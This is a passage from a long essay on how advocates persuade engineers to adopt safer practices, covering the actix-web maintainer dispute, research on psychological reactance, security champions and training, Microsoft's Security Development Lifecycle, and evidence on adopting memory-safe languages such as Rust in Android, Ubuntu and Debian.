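Klabnik attributes the intensity of the reaction partly to anxiety about Rust itself. Whenever someone finds a bug in `unsafe` code, outsiders cite it as proof that Rust doesn't deliver what it promises. Actix-web was prominent, topped a well-known speed ranking and apparently ran at Microsoft, so its faults seemed to put everyone's reputation at risk. Kim eventually responded to the first round of criticism by accepting changes that removed much of the `unsafe` code, but he rejected more corrections in the second.

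The third round began on 16 January with an article by Sergey Davidoff, who wrote that the maintainers had refused to investigate the fault. But in the statement DevClass quotes, Kim said he had believed that his `unsafe` code was correct, and that he was still thinking about how to solve the problem when two personal comments made him angry enough to delete the report. He called the deletion "a stupid idea" and apologised. He also wrote that he had spent less time with the community after each round. Slashdot's *Framework Developer 'Ragequits' Open Source Community, Citing Negative Comments* reproduces an account from The Register in which Kim said he rejected corrections only when he thought he had a better or more creative solution.

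One Slashdot reader who had looked through the original discussion thought all but one or two of the comments were respectful. That reader could be right, and Kim could still have had good reason to be distressed. Klabnik puts the Rust forum on Reddit at about 87,000 subscribers, so if one in a thousand had written an insult, Kim would have received about 87. An advocate who publicises a colleague's fault to that many people can't control what they send him, however carefully she words her own complaint.

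Kim took the code off its public page and at first threatened to delete it. More than 120 GitHub users signed a letter of sympathy. Rob Ede, a programmer in London who needed the framework for his job, began organising a copy under a new name. He told Rust Magazine that he gave this up when Kim restored the code within days and put Yuki Okushi in charge. From February to May, Ede spent much of his spare time checking the `unsafe` code, replacing much of it and explaining the rest in comments.

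Davidoff wrote the fix for the fault he had publicised. *Remove unsound custom Cell* (Davidoff, 2020), which the project accepted on 19 July, replaced Kim's container with a standard one that halts the program if two parts try to change the same data at once. Actix released version 3.0 in September. In the announcement, the new maintainers wrote that they had dealt with every known concern about memory errors, and they thanked Davidoff and another critic for their perseverance. The project was still receiving security reports in August 2026, when Openwall (2026) published one about interrupted uploads that leave the server waiting forever.

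The project later accepted the critics' corrections without conflict. But the people who accepted them in 2020 already shared the critics' view of `unsafe` code, so this isn't evidence that a gentler tone would have persuaded Kim.

### Experiments on commands and reproaches

Experiments can isolate the effect of an advocate's wording, which case histories can't do. The psychologist Jack Brehm proposed reactance theory in 1966. According to the handbook chapter *Freedom and Reactance to Autonomy Threat*, he assumed that people often want to restore a freedom that someone threatens. A programmer told that she must write tests first may avoid doing so partly to show that the choice is hers. Brehm expected the reaction to be stronger when the freedom matters more to the person.

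For decades researchers had no accepted way to measure reactance. In 2005 Dillard and Shen tested messages about flossing and about limiting alcohol on roughly 200 students each. They found that a combination of anger and negative thoughts about the message measured reactance best. *Antecedents to psychological reactance* (Shen, 2015) replicated this measure in an online experiment with 814 people, who each saw one of sixteen kinds of health message. Threatening language and descriptions of what people would lose by not acting increased reactance. Describing what they would gain and offering a choice of actions reduced it, and these two approaches helped most when the language was threatening.

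Freedom-threatening language has a reliable but small effect. Li and Shi (2026), in *Message effects on psychological reactance*, pooled 33 studies published between 2005 and 2024. Compared with milder wording, such language had a correlation of 0.20 with reactance, 0.21 with anger and 0.17 with negative thoughts. If half the readers of a message got the freedom-threatening version and half got the mild one, a correlation of 0.20 would mean that about 60% of the first group had above-average reactance, compared with 40% of the second.

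The effect on persuasion is smaller still. According to Chou, who summarises the same meta-analysis, reactance had a correlation of −0.23 with persuasion. If wording influenced persuasion only through reactance, the two figures would multiply:

0.20 × (−0.23) = −0.046

About 52% of those who read the controlling version would be harder to persuade than average, compared with 48% of the others. This calculation is rough, since some readers may report reactance because they already disagreed. But it suggests that one controlling message rarely decides whether someone adopts a practice.

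Engineers such as Hansson complained more about reproach than about commands. A thesis, *Antecedents of reactance to a UV exposure intervention* (2005), tested whether criticising people's past behaviour provokes reactance beyond any caused by a threat to their freedom, and found only mild support. It recommended making the criticism more noticeable in later studies.

Better evidence comes from research on how meat eaters see vegetarians. For *Do-Gooder Derogation* (2012), Minson and Monin asked people what words they associated with vegetarians. Forty-seven per cent named something negative, and people who expected vegetarians to feel morally superior chose words that were more negative. In a second study, participants rated vegetarians either before or after imagining how vegetarians would judge the morals of meat eaters. Those who imagined the judgement first gave lower ratings.

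In these studies, expecting a reproach from vegetarians was enough to provoke hostility, even though no vegetarian had reproached anyone. An advocate may therefore meet some hostility just for following a demanding practice in front of people who don't, and careful wording can't remove all of it.

Reputation can have a similar effect. In *The Ironic Impact of Activists* (2013), Bashir and colleagues found that people saw typical feminists and environmentalists as militant and eccentric. Participants were also less willing to take up environmentally friendly behaviour when its advocate fitted this stereotype. In *Fear and Loathing of Rust. Help!*, a discussion on a forum for Rust users, one programmer recalls telling a young developer that Rust was a really cool language, getting an odd reaction, and later wondering whether he had come across as a "fanboy". Another thinks that hype and talk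 of a Rust "cult" make more people aware of the language but fewer willing to accept it. These are anecdotes from Rust's supporters, but they suggest that a stereotype can make advocates less persuasive even when they have accused nobody.

### When extreme advocates help moderate ones

Harsh advocates may nevertheless help moderate ones in the same movement. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg tested this in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022), with two online experiments on 2,772 people. Participants read about a moderate animal-rights or climate group, and some also read about a group that used radical methods, such as destroying property. The group with radical methods made the moderate one look less extreme by contrast, and support for the moderate one rose. Radical aims did not have this effect.

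A later study outside the laboratory supports the same conclusion. In 2024 Ostarek and colleagues reported surveys of 1,415 people in Britain before and after the climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted a motorway for a week. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also became more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate organisation. The study had no separate comparison group because everyone could have heard about the protests, so other news from that week may have contributed to the increase in support.

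This contrast helps only if the audience sees the moderates and the radicals as separate groups. The public can easily tell Friends of the Earth from protesters sitting on a motorway. The young developer who may have suspected a "fanboy" apparently did not make that kind of distinction. In a team of eight, the harsh advocate and the reasonable one are often the same person. The kernel dispute, in which Torvalds rebuked Hector Martin over social media and later ruled for the Rust developers, is consistent with the contrast effect but doesn't demonstrate it.

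### How far these findings apply to engineers

Most of the reactance research concerns strangers reading a single message about their own health. *Words that trigger* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) pooled 35 studies with 10,658 participants, but it excluded behaviour that benefits others, such as organ donation, according to PsyPost's *Forceful language makes people resist health advice*. An engineer who skips tests puts her colleagues and users at risk as well as herself. Her choice resembles the excluded behaviour at least as much as smoking does, and she may accept that other people have a right to make demands of her.

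Other differences suggest that engineers would react more strongly than the participants in these experiments. Engineers hear the same advocates for years, often in front of colleagues whose opinion affects their careers. If Brehm was right that people defend important freedoms more strongly, a programmer may mind being told how to write code more than being told to floss. But she can check a technical claim, which a student reading about alcohol mostly can't, so good evidence may outweigh an irritating tone. The experiments make it plausible that accusation adds to resentment among engineers, but they give no reason to think that it usually matters more than a slow tool or an unfair division of work.

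### Rewriting an accusation at full strength

Martin's statement that programmers should feel bad if they lack TDD or an equally effective method makes a good exercise, because his post contains a serious demand underneath it. An advocate could put that demand to her team like this:

"Before we release this program, it needs tests that finish in minutes and that we trust enough to release it when they pass. Then any of us can tidy the code without fear of breaking it. Adding tests to the old billing code will be slow. I write my tests first, but you could write yours afterwards, or test the whole system at once if that runs fast enough. If you think this code can do without tests, I'd like you to show me how we'd notice that a change had broken it."

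The demand is now about what the program needs rather than how a programmer should feel, so a colleague can disagree without defending her character. It is also slightly tougher than Martin's, because it keeps both of his conditions and adds a deadline. Without a deadline, a programmer can feel bad for years without writing a test.

The second sentence gives Martin's own reason, worded as a gain because Shen found that messages about gains provoke less reactance than messages about losses. Admitting that the billing code will be slow work follows the advice in Climate Matters' *When communication meets reactance* to acknowledge difficulties. It also shows colleagues that the advocate has thought about what she is asking of them.

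Climate Matters also recommends "could" instead of "must". Using "could" throughout the message would turn a requirement into a suggestion. Here "needs" applies to the standard and "could" to the ways of meeting it, so the team has a real choice and the advocate doesn't give up anything she has evidence for. The alternatives also specify what Martin's phrase "something as effective" allows. The last sentence lets a colleague refuse if she can answer the technical question.

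Nobody has tested this rewrite on engineers. A company could do so by randomly using one of two wordings for the same code review request and counting how many programmers add the tests after each.

### Whether polite advocates get ignored

Advocates who defend harshness can point to results. Hansson compared test-first "fundamentalism" to abstinence-only sex education. InfoQ's *Examining the 'TDD is Dead' Controversy* describes reactions ranging from "of course" to "that's so stupid", which led to the five conversations. Beck disagreed that TDD was dead but was glad that Hansson had "set fire to it". A mild post about the limits of unit tests would probably have attracted far less attention. The first outcry over actix-web also ended with Kim accepting safer code.

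In both cases harshness brought attention, which helps an advocate nobody has heard more than one whose listener has heard her and disagrees. By the third round Kim knew what the critics wanted, and more pressure drove him out without changing his mind about how to write the code. The critics eventually got their corrections, so someone who cares only about the software could count the campaign as a success. But it took months of volunteer work by Ede, Davidoff and others, and the project lost the person who knew the code best.

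Polite criticism sometimes works quickly. In *A Happy Day for Rust*, Klabnik describes a change to rustup, the official installer for Rust, that its small team had announced on a developers' forum and in a newsletter. Many users missed the announcement and found that their automated builds had failed. They filed a respectful report, and the team decided to release a new version that restored the old behaviour. Klabnik had feared another quarrel like the one over actix-web. The case was easy, though, because the users wanted the team to undo a recent change and the failures made the problem impossible to overlook. Some people also posted angrily elsewhere, so not all of the criticism was polite.

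An advocate who meets a polite refusal can also be firmer without being insulting. RustSec's entry on the actix fault is public, lists the safe versions and contains nothing about Kim's character. Anyone choosing a framework could read it and choose a different one, which puts pressure on a maintainer even if he never answers a message. Ede's plan to continue the project under another name would have given users a safer version without Kim's consent. Hector Martin asked what works if shaming does not, and these are partial answers. They take more work than a social media post and depend on users having another version or framework to move to.

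## Spreading secure coding through colleagues and training

Even a well-worded request can fail because the person who receives it has more to lose than to gain by agreeing. Herley (2009) argues in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* that people who ignore security advice are usually making a sensible decision about their time, although security experts have often blamed laziness.

### Herley's arithmetic

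Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, was writing about ordinary computer users. Everyone who follows a piece of advice spends time on it, but an attack harms only the few who fall victim. Herley therefore thinks advice does more good than harm only if

cost of following it < reduction in the chance of harm × size of the harm

One of his examples is phishing, in which a criminal's website imitates a real one, such as a bank's, to steal passwords. Experts taught users to spot fakes by reading web addresses carefully. Herley took the share of users who fell victim each year to be 0.37% and supposed that each lost ten hours sorting it out. The average user's expected loss was therefore

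0.0037 × 10 hours × 60 minutes = 2.22 minutes a year

Reading web addresses for one minute a day takes 365 minutes a year, 164 times the time it is meant to save. Including stolen money adds little to the loss, since Herley had estimated American phishing losses at $60 million a year, or 33 cents for each adult online, and banks usually refunded the victims.

The minute a day is an assumption, and a user who checks addresses only when an email asks her to log in might spend five minutes a year. The advice would then take about twice as much time as it saves, which makes the case against it much weaker. Some people also face more risk than average, such as an accountant who can transfer a company's money. Herley wants experts to take users' time into account, drop outdated advice and say which of the rest matters most. He doesn't encourage anyone to ignore security advice.

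### When the harm falls on other people

A programmer can do the same arithmetic, but she may leave out the people who use her program. Suppose a security checklist takes ten minutes for each change and she makes 200 changes a year, which adds up to about 33 hours. Without the checklist, there is a 2% chance each year that an attacker exploits one of her mistakes and she has to spend 40 hours on repairs. Her expected loss is 0.8 hours a year, so she has good reason to skip the checklist. But if 50,000 customers would also lose an hour each in the attack, their expected loss is 1,000 hours a year. Counting everyone's time, the checklist is worthwhile even if it prevents only one such attack in 30.

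Economists use the term externality for a burden that one person's decision places on others. In Herley's example, experts impose effort on users. The programmer also creates an externality when she saves herself effort and leaves her customers with the risk. Her refusal may be rational for her and still be the wrong decision overall. An advocate can therefore fairly ask her to do more than her own interest requires, but has no grounds for assuming ill will.

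The employer often doesn't bear the full cost of a software failure either. *S3C2 Summit 2024-08* (Miller, Enck and colleagues, 2025) summarises a meeting of 14 practitioners from ten American government agencies. Several pointed out that no law in the United States made software producers liable when their products failed in ordinary use. Some wanted such a law, while others feared that very few people would then be willing to write software.

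Inside a company, security work competes with deadlines, and developers have little choice but to put it second if their manager rewards only features. *An Industry Perspective on Software Vulnerability Management* (2026), a review of earlier research, found several studies in which developers described security as "nice to have" or as a compliance obligation, and struggled to find time for it when new features took priority.

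### Developers are not the enemy

An advocate can also reduce the effort that secure coding takes. In *Developers are Not the Enemy!* (2016), Matthew Green and Matthew Smith argue that security mechanisms are often too complicated, slow and error-prone for the people who have to use them, and that this causes many security failures. Researchers had already made this argument about ordinary users, and Green and Smith extended it to programmers, who depend on libraries of ready-made code for tasks such as encryption.

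Suppose a programmer using an encryption library has to choose how to encrypt a customer database. One option always encrypts the same text the same way, so a thief can see which customers share a diagnosis without being able to read it. The program still works and passes its tests, so the programmer gets no warning that she chose badly. A better library would offer one function that takes the data and a key and handles the other choices safely.

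At an earlier workshop, Green and Smith proposed in *Developers Are Users Too* that cryptographic libraries be designed for ordinary developers instead of cryptographers. They wanted designers to treat a developer's misuse of a library as a critical failure. This moves the extra work to specialists, who can do it once for everybody.

Research on programming contests gives this view some support. *Security Incentivization* (2026) describes a coding competition in which most teams failed to build correct security mechanisms, mainly because they misunderstood security concepts. Even careful programmers can make such mistakes. But these mistakes are also an argument for training, since even a well-designed encryption function can't help a programmer who doesn't realise she needs encryption.

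### Seeing a colleague use the tool

A developer can easily learn what a security tool requires and what it catches by watching someone else use it. Xiao, Witschey and Murphy-Hill interviewed 42 professional developers about their use of such tools. Witschey, Zielinska and colleagues used the results to design a survey, described in *Quantifying Developers' Adoption of Security Tools* (2015). They note that the interviewed developers seldom learned about tools from one another, but that this worked well when it happened. Some developers had declined the tools because only trusted people used their software. All those whose employers required the tools used them.

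The researchers first sent the survey to developers at 14 companies. Of the 194 who described their habits, 64 used security tools at least occasionally. To reach more users, the researchers offered gift cards and sent the survey to five mailing lists for people who used particular tools. They threw out 313 responses finished in under five minutes because bots seemed to have filled in many of them. Of the 61 people left, 59 used security tools.

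Respondents rated their agreement with statements on a five-point scale. The table gives odds ratios for some of these statements. Each ratio is the factor by which the odds of using security tools rise with one extra point of agreement.

| Statement | Odds ratio |
| --- | --- |
| I have seen what others do using security tools | 4.46 |
| My superiors expect me to use them | 4.37 |
| Using them is, or would be, cost-effective | 3.95 |
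| People here who use them have more prestige | 3.16 |
| My organisation holds frequent training on software security | 2.64 |
| My superiors reward me for writing secure software | 1.84 |
| I work on software for which security is very important | 1.49 |

If 25% of a group of developers use security tools, the odds of use are one to three. In a group that agreed one point more with the first statement, the odds would be 4.46 to three, so about 60% would use them. One point more agreement with the last statement would raise the share only to about 33%. An advocate who keeps explaining how important security is may therefore be working on the wrong thing. Emerson Murphy-Hill, who led the research, said in Dark Reading's *What Drives A Developer To Use Security Tools* that seeing a colleague use a tool is a better testimonial than an outside recommendation.

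The survey can't show that watching colleagues causes adoption. Someone who already uses a tool has more opportunities to see others use it, and people on a mailing list about a tool constantly read about other users. Since nearly all the mailing-list respondents used tools and most of the company respondents did not, any other difference between the two groups could also look like a cause of adoption.

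Witschey and colleagues also modeled all the statements together. Having seen others use the tools remained the strongest predictor, with an odds ratio of 3.69, while the expectations of superiors dropped out of the model. Automatic checking of the developer's code remained a predictor, but that result is partly circular, because the researchers counted people as regular users if tools checked their code automatically.

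Still, a demonstration takes so little effort that an advocate doesn't need strong evidence to try one. Witschey and colleagues suggest pair programming, in which two people work on code together, or demonstrations led by developers. An advocate could run the tool on her own code in front of the team. Her colleagues would see it catch one of her mistakes, and perhaps raise a false alarm, without her commenting on their standards.

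### What Microsoft did after the 2002 memo

On 15 January 2002, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates sent a memo telling all full-time employees to choose security when they had to choose between adding features and fixing security problems. The Register, a technology news site, printed the memo and suspected it was a "PR smokescreen".

Microsoft had already tried persuasion and help. Its Secure Windows Initiative trained teams and helped them review their designs and code. In CODE Magazine's *Interview with Microsoft's Steve Lipner*, Lipner, who worked on security at Microsoft, recalls that by the end of 2001 it was clear that Windows needed more. By then, the team behind Microsoft's .NET runtime had stopped all other work before release to concentrate on security.

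The Windows team followed in February 2002, when 7,000 programmers were to stop development for the month and take security training, according to a USENIX slide that cites the New York Times. Redmond Channel Partner's *Nearly One Year Later, Trustworthy Computing a Work in Progress* (2003) reports that work on Windows Server 2003 nearly stopped.

Around 2004, senior managers approved a permanent process, the Security Development Lifecycle (SDL). Lipner and Howard (2005), in *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle*, describe the activities it adds to each phase of development:

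- During design, the team writes a threat model, which lists ways an attacker could misuse the program and what should stop each one.
- While writing the code, programmers run static analysis tools on it.
- The team also reviews the code and tests its security.

Michael Howard, one of the process's main authors, also wanted software to run with as few privileges as possible and to leave rarely needed features switched off. In eWeek's *Microsoft Claims Security Win with New Development Rules*, he calls this "absolutely mandatory", on orders from Gates and Steve Ballmer, then chief executive.

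In an interview that Microsoft published, Howard said that Windows Server 2003 had 63% fewer critical or important vulnerabilities in its first year than Windows 2000. But it went on sale in April 2003, before managers had approved the SDL, so the comparison mostly measures the halt and early versions of the later steps. It also can't separate the effect of training from the effect of switching features off. And the number of known flaws depends partly on how hard outsiders look for them, which may have differed between the two products.

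Outside commentators were less flattering but took no measurements of their own. MCPmag's *Viewpoint* (2003) noted that Microsoft released two new critical security bulletins the night before it launched Windows Server 2003. The bulletins concerned products already in use, so they are little evidence of how secure the new one was. *Viewpoint* also predicted that systems built under the new policy would take several years to make up even half of the servers in use, so customers would notice the improvement long after the programmers had done the work.

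The reported figures don't cover how Microsoft's programmers felt about the process, so the case can't show that requirements avoid resentment. Managers did delay a major product to give people time for security, whereas an advocate who only sends a memo leaves them to find that time themselves. Five years after Gates's message, Howard wrote in *Lessons Learned from Five Years of Building More Secure Software* that tools were critical only "to a point" and that there was no silver bullet.

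### Security champions

Few companies can stop work for a month, so many instead appoint security champions, developers who act as their team's contact for security. *Secure Software Engineering in the Financial Services* (2021) describes financial companies that trained senior programmers for the role. The champions answer colleagues' first questions, review code for flaws and talk to the security specialists. Their basic training takes only a few days, but they keep learning afterwards. A speaker quoted in *Collaborative Application Security Testing for DevSecOps* (2022) adds that a champion has to know when a problem is beyond her knowledge and call in the specialists.

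A champion also has an advantage over an outside advocate, because she has to follow the rules she recommends. Becker, Parkin and Sasse (2017) explain in *Finding Security Champions in Blends of Organisational Culture* that security managers usually write policies for the official version of people's work, which differs from the work people actually do each day. A champion can report, for example, that a required scan takes 40 minutes and that her colleagues make ten changes a day. If the specialists then shorten the scan, she has removed a cause of resentment that encouragement could not have removed.

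The role can also leave a security champion with extra work that nobody else wanted. Gutfleisch, Schöps and colleagues (2023), in *Security Champions Without Support*, followed five development teams at a large e-commerce company that had appointed champions. They assessed the teams' security practices and conducted 15 interviews. Adoption varied widely between teams. The champions differed in knowledge and commitment, but agreed that neither management nor the company's security experts gave them enough support. Five teams are too few to tell how much of the variation came from the champions themselves.

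*Four Approaches to Security Champions Programs*, a guide from the software security non-profit OWASP, describes a worse case, in which a company named champions mainly to show progress to its stakeholders and gave them no training, time or budget. Colleagues in such a company may learn to see security as a matter of appearances, which makes the next advocate's job harder.

Research and practitioners' accounts from 2025 and 2026 mostly confirm these problems. In a talk, Opdenbusch (2025) listed missing management support, conflicting duties and lack of time among the obstacles that research had identified. At a conference in June 2026, a former champion and a security engineer who had seen the programmes both fail and succeed discussed how to make them work. In the slides, *Security Champions*, Hocke and Cano advise organisers to avoid overloading champions mentally, including through the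 design of the programme itself.

In *S3C2 Summit 2025-09*, Rahman, Acar and colleagues (2026) report the views of ten practitioners from eight organisations on security culture. The participants thought that leaders can set expectations, but that a practice lasts only when developers believe that it is worthwhile and that the organisation supports it. They also worried about junior engineers who rely on AI to write code and often lack a basic understanding of networks and build systems, which makes the risks harder to explain to them. Participants in a similar meeting for government staff, summarised in *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (2026), said that compliance rules had considerably improved security but were a poor way to motivate people.

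None of this work compares similar teams with and without a champion, so the size of the benefit remains unknown. Many organisations don't measure it either. Forrester's *Four Things You Should Know About Security Champions Networks (But Probably Don’t)* reports that 7% use dedicated tools to measure changes in risk or behaviour. The UK Health Security Agency tells its teams to give champions time and training, but the indicators in its *Security champions* (2025) cover whether a team has an active, trained champion and how often the champion attends meetings, so a team could meet them all without fixing any flaws.

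### Champions, courses and safer defaults

Champions take up more staff time than the small number of specialists behind them suggests. Secure Code Warrior, a company that sells security training, gives the example of Sage, a software company with more than 200 champions. If each spends 3.5 hours a week building skills, the total is over 700 hours a week, the equivalent of at least 20 full-time jobs.

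Training courses also take up working time, and their results are easy to misjudge, because a developer can complete a course on database attacks and still write code that is vulnerable to them. Haney and Lutters's *From Compliance to Impact*, a year-long study of a security awareness programme at an American government agency, contrasts programmes that measure how many people complete the training with programmes that change behaviour.

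With a safer default, developers get the secure choice without doing anything. For example, a web framework might automatically keep user input out of database commands, even if the programmer doesn't know to do so.

| | Cost | Reach | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Champions | Several hours a week for each champion, plus specialists' time | One team each, as far as the champion's time and standing allow | Case studies, surveys and practitioners' accounts, with no comparison of similar teams |
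| Training courses | Days or weeks for everyone who attends | Those who attend, until they forget or leave | A moderate association with tool use in the 2015 survey; Microsoft's figures mix training with other changes |
| Safer defaults | Much work for a few designers, plus the cost of changing old code | Everyone who uses the library or framework | Good for the particular error, because anyone can test whether it is still possible; weaker for the total harm prevented |

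Researchers can test defaults more easily than the other two, by giving programmers the same task with different libraries and comparing the code. Acar, Backes and colleagues (2017) ran such a controlled experiment with Python developers in *Comparing the Usability of Cryptographic APIs*. A similar test of champions would need dozens of teams and probably a year or more.

When many programmers make the same mistake, an advocate should therefore try to change the default first. This requires the least effort from her colleagues and gives them little to resent, provided that the new library works well and someone else does most of the conversion. Old code limits this approach. Participants in the meeting that Miller and colleagues describe said that new graduates used safer frameworks where they could, but often had to work with older code that didn't use them.

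Defaults also can't replace knowledge of a particular program. A framework can keep a visitor from tampering with a hospital's database, but someone who knows how the hospital works has to notice that receptionists shouldn't be able to open psychiatric notes. A champion on the team is well placed to do so if her manager gives her time to look.

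## Deciding whether to require memory-safe languages

A memory-safe language makes every line of a program safer by default, but only if programmers use it. Advocates therefore have to decide how strongly to promote it. Some recommend the language and leave the choice to others, while some have required it for building software that many people depend on.

### How many flaws memory errors cause

Microsoft in 2019 and Google's Chrome team in 2020 each attributed about 70% of the serious security flaws in their products to memory errors. The Android Open Source Project says such errors have been the largest source of flaws in Android since its first release.

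Google then moved more of Android's new code to memory-safe languages. Android had 223 memory flaws in 2019 and 85 in 2022, according to the security company ThreatDown, and their share of all Android flaws fell from 76% to 24% over six years. The Hacker News (2025) puts the 2024 count below 50. Vander Stoep (2025) reports in *Rust in Android* that the share fell below 20% for the first time in 2025.

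These percentages make Android's overall improvement look larger than it was. If 223 flaws were 76% of the total, Android had about 70 flaws of other kinds in 2019. The same arithmetic gives up to about 160 in 2024, so the total fell by roughly 30% while memory flaws fell by almost 80%. The count of other flaws may have risen only because people looked harder for them. Memory flaws also deserve extra weight, because attackers can combine them to get past a system's other defences.

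Vander Stoep also compares the languages directly. Google had found one potential memory flaw, before release, in Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with a historical rate of about 1,000 per million for C and C++. A rate based on one flaw is uncertain, but even if the true rate were five times as high, it would be about a thousandth of the C and C++ rate. A stronger objection to the comparison is that much of the Rust is recent, so its flaws have had less time to surface.

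The same figures are evidence against the common complaint that `unsafe` blocks make Rust's safety guarantees meaningless. About 4% of Android's Rust code, or 200,000 lines, is in these blocks. If those lines had as many memory flaws per line as C, Google should eventually find about 200 in them.

### Why a rule for new code works quickly

An organisation with millions of lines of C++ may not have to wait decades for a rule about new code to make much difference, because old code usually contains fewer undiscovered flaws than new code. People have had longer to find and fix them. In 2024 Google's security team estimated that five-year-old code has between 3.4 and 7.4 times fewer flaws per line than new code.

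For a simple model, suppose programmers add the same amount of C++ every year, each year's code brings 100 memory flaws, and people find and fix 30% of the remaining flaws annually. After five years, 17% of a year's flaws remain (0.7 multiplied by itself five times), which is about six times fewer and so within Google's range. The total settles at 333, because fixing 30% of 333 removes the 100 flaws that arrive each year. If a share p of new code then moves to a language that prevents these flaws, the number left after n years is

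333 × (1 − p + p × 0.7ⁿ)

| Years after the switch | Flaws left if all new code is memory-safe | Flaws left if half of it is |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 333 | 333 |
| 1 | 233 | 283 |
| 3 | 114 | 224 |
| 5 | 56 | 195 |

In this model, writing all new code in a memory-safe language removes 83% of the flaws in five years, even if nobody rewrites any old code. The model also gives a reason not to rewrite the oldest code first. Only about 3% of the original flaws remain in ten-year-old code, so rewriting it would remove few of them and could introduce new mistakes.

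Android's memory flaws fell by 62% between 2019 and 2022, close to the 66% that the model predicts for a complete switch, which Android's programmers hadn't made. Vander Stoep's charts show that Google's own programmers added very little Rust and far more C++ to Android before 2023, so Rust can't explain most of the early improvement. More code in Java and Kotlin, which are also memory-safe, probably contributed, as did better testing and defences built into the system.

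### What Rust does not prevent

The best public evidence on Rust's limits comes from Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux published by Canonical. Ubuntu has replaced the GNU project's core utilities, the small C programs that copy, list and delete files, with Rust versions from a project called uutils.

Canonical hired the security firm Zellic to examine the Rust versions. Ubuntu's *An update on rust-coreutils* reports that two rounds of checks found 113 issues. *Security audit of rust-coreutils* (Coopersmith, 2026) quotes the first round's summary, which rated seven of the 73 findings critical and eleven high-impact. Canonical published 44 of the flaws in the CVE catalogue.

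The largest group of these flaws involved timing. The `install` command, for example, deleted an old file and then created a new one with the same name. Between the two steps, another user with access to the folder could use that name for a link to the system's password file. If an administrator had run the command, the second step would follow the link and overwrite the passwords. Rust checks how a program uses its own memory, but it can't detect that a file name now refers to a different file.

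Other flaws came from small differences in behaviour. corrode's *Bugs Rust Won't Catch* describes a safeguard meant to protect the top folder, `/`, from `chmod`, a command that changes who may use a file. The safeguard compared only the text of the name, so `/../`, which refers to the same folder, got past it. The GNU version of `kill` treats `-1` as the number of a signal and requires the user to name a program to send it to. The Rust version treated it as an instruction to stop every program the user could see.

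Zellic found no buffer overflows or use of freed memory in the Rust versions. The GNU versions have had several memory errors over the past few years, including a buffer overflow fixed in 2026. corrode, which sells Rust training, concedes that GNU has had 40 years to remove the kinds of flaws found in the Rust versions, and that the audit can't prove that no memory errors remain. It also points out that C makes the timing flaws easier to avoid in some ways, since C programmers habitually keep using an open file instead of looking up its name again.

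An advocate can therefore honestly promise far fewer memory errors in new code, but if she promises secure software, the first serious logic error will make her look dishonest.

### Degrees of compulsion

Advocates have several ways to get a memory-safe language used, and each leaves less room for people who disagree.

| Degree | Case | What someone who disagrees can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recommendation | Guidance from US security agencies | Ignore it |
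| Default for new code | Android | Make a case for C++ |
| Dependency that others must accept | Debian's APT | Get Rust working, keep an old version or leave |
| Rewrite | Ubuntu's core utilities | Switch back to the GNU versions |
| Law | The US Defense Department's Ada rule | Apply for an exemption |

### US guidance and the reply from C++ developers

In November 2022 the US National Security Agency recommended moving away from C and C++ where possible. The FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, used the strongest wording in October 2024. In *Product Security Bad Practices*, they called it dangerous to start a new product line for critical infrastructure in a memory-unsafe language when a safe alternative was readily available. They also wanted makers of existing products to publish a memory-safety plan by 1 January 2026.

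The guidance was voluntary, so a company without a plan on that date faced no penalty under it. In June 2025 the NSA and CISA published a milder guide, *Memory Safe Languages*, which recommended gradual adoption and acknowledged that rewriting everything is often impractical.

Bjarne Stroustrup, who designed C++, answered the NSA in December 2022 with *A call to action*. He objected that the agency treated C and C++ as one language and ignored decades of improvement. He also argued that safety means more than memory safety, and that the world depends on too much C++ to replace it soon. He proposed "profiles", sets of rules that a programmer can switch on for a piece of code and that the compiler then enforces.

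The technical disagreement is about whether a compiler can check ordinary C++ well enough. Suppose a function takes two lists and returns a reference to an item in one of them. If the caller then deletes the first list, the reference may no longer be valid. A Rust function's declaration shows whether it is, but a C++ function's declaration doesn't. Sean Baxter, who proposed adding Rust-style checks to C++, argued that profiles could not reliably catch such errors without this information. A profile could forbid functions like this one, but that would reject a lot of ordinary C++.

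The C++ standards committee preferred profiles to Baxter's proposal, but profiles were not ready for the 2026 version of the language. That version does include optional standard library checks that catch some out-of-bounds errors. In 2025 Stroustrup urged the committee to hurry, partly because of what he called "unprecedented, serious attacks on C++". Official advice thus provoked some resentment among C++ developers, but it also seems to have pushed them towards making their language safer.

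### Android's default for new code

At Google, the main objections to Rust were that security measures slow programmers down and that `unsafe` code undermines the benefit. Vander Stoep answers the first objection by comparing Rust and C++ changes of similar size by Android programmers, many of whom use both languages. The Rust changes needed about 20% fewer revisions and spent about 25% less time in review. Programmers had to roll back medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ changes of those sizes.

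Part of this advantage may have causes other than the language. A change to C++ is more likely to touch old, complicated code, and the programmers who took up Rust early may have been unusually keen, like the Microsoft teams that volunteered for test-driven development. Still, the comparison lets an advocate point to a benefit that colleagues notice within weeks, which preventive practices usually lack.

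The one potential flaw in Android's Rust code was a buffer overflow in code for reading images. Android's memory allocator would have stopped attackers from exploiting it, because it surrounds large blocks of memory with forbidden areas and halts any program that writes into those areas. Google kept such defences after adopting Rust and is preparing a course on writing `unsafe` code. It also didn't ban C++, which still made up nearly half of the systems code its programmers added to Android in the first nine months of 2025.

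### Debian's dependency on Rust

In announcing that APT would require Rust, Klode argued that the code that reads package files and checks signatures on downloads would strongly benefit from a memory-safe language and better tests. Such code handles data from outside, so a memory error in it is especially dangerous. Linuxiac's *APT 3.3.6 Released with Security Fix for Download Verification Bypass* (2026) reports that the developers fixed some out-of-bounds memory errors in APT in November 2026. These errors support Klode's general argument.

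The objections concerned the tone, one maintainer's right to decide, and the volunteers who would have to get Rust working on old processors. Klode accepted the criticism of his tone but said he had been paraphrasing a conversation with another prominent developer. He quoted their July 2025 chat, in which the developer said old ports could not keep holding Debian back. Klode had been thinking of the end of 2025 but said he was open to May 2026.

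Klode had therefore already offered more time, but to someone who agreed with him. The volunteers who needed that time saw a six-month deadline first. Another reply pointed out that APT already depended on software available only in Rust. This made the new requirement a smaller change than it sounded, and Klode could have said so at the start.

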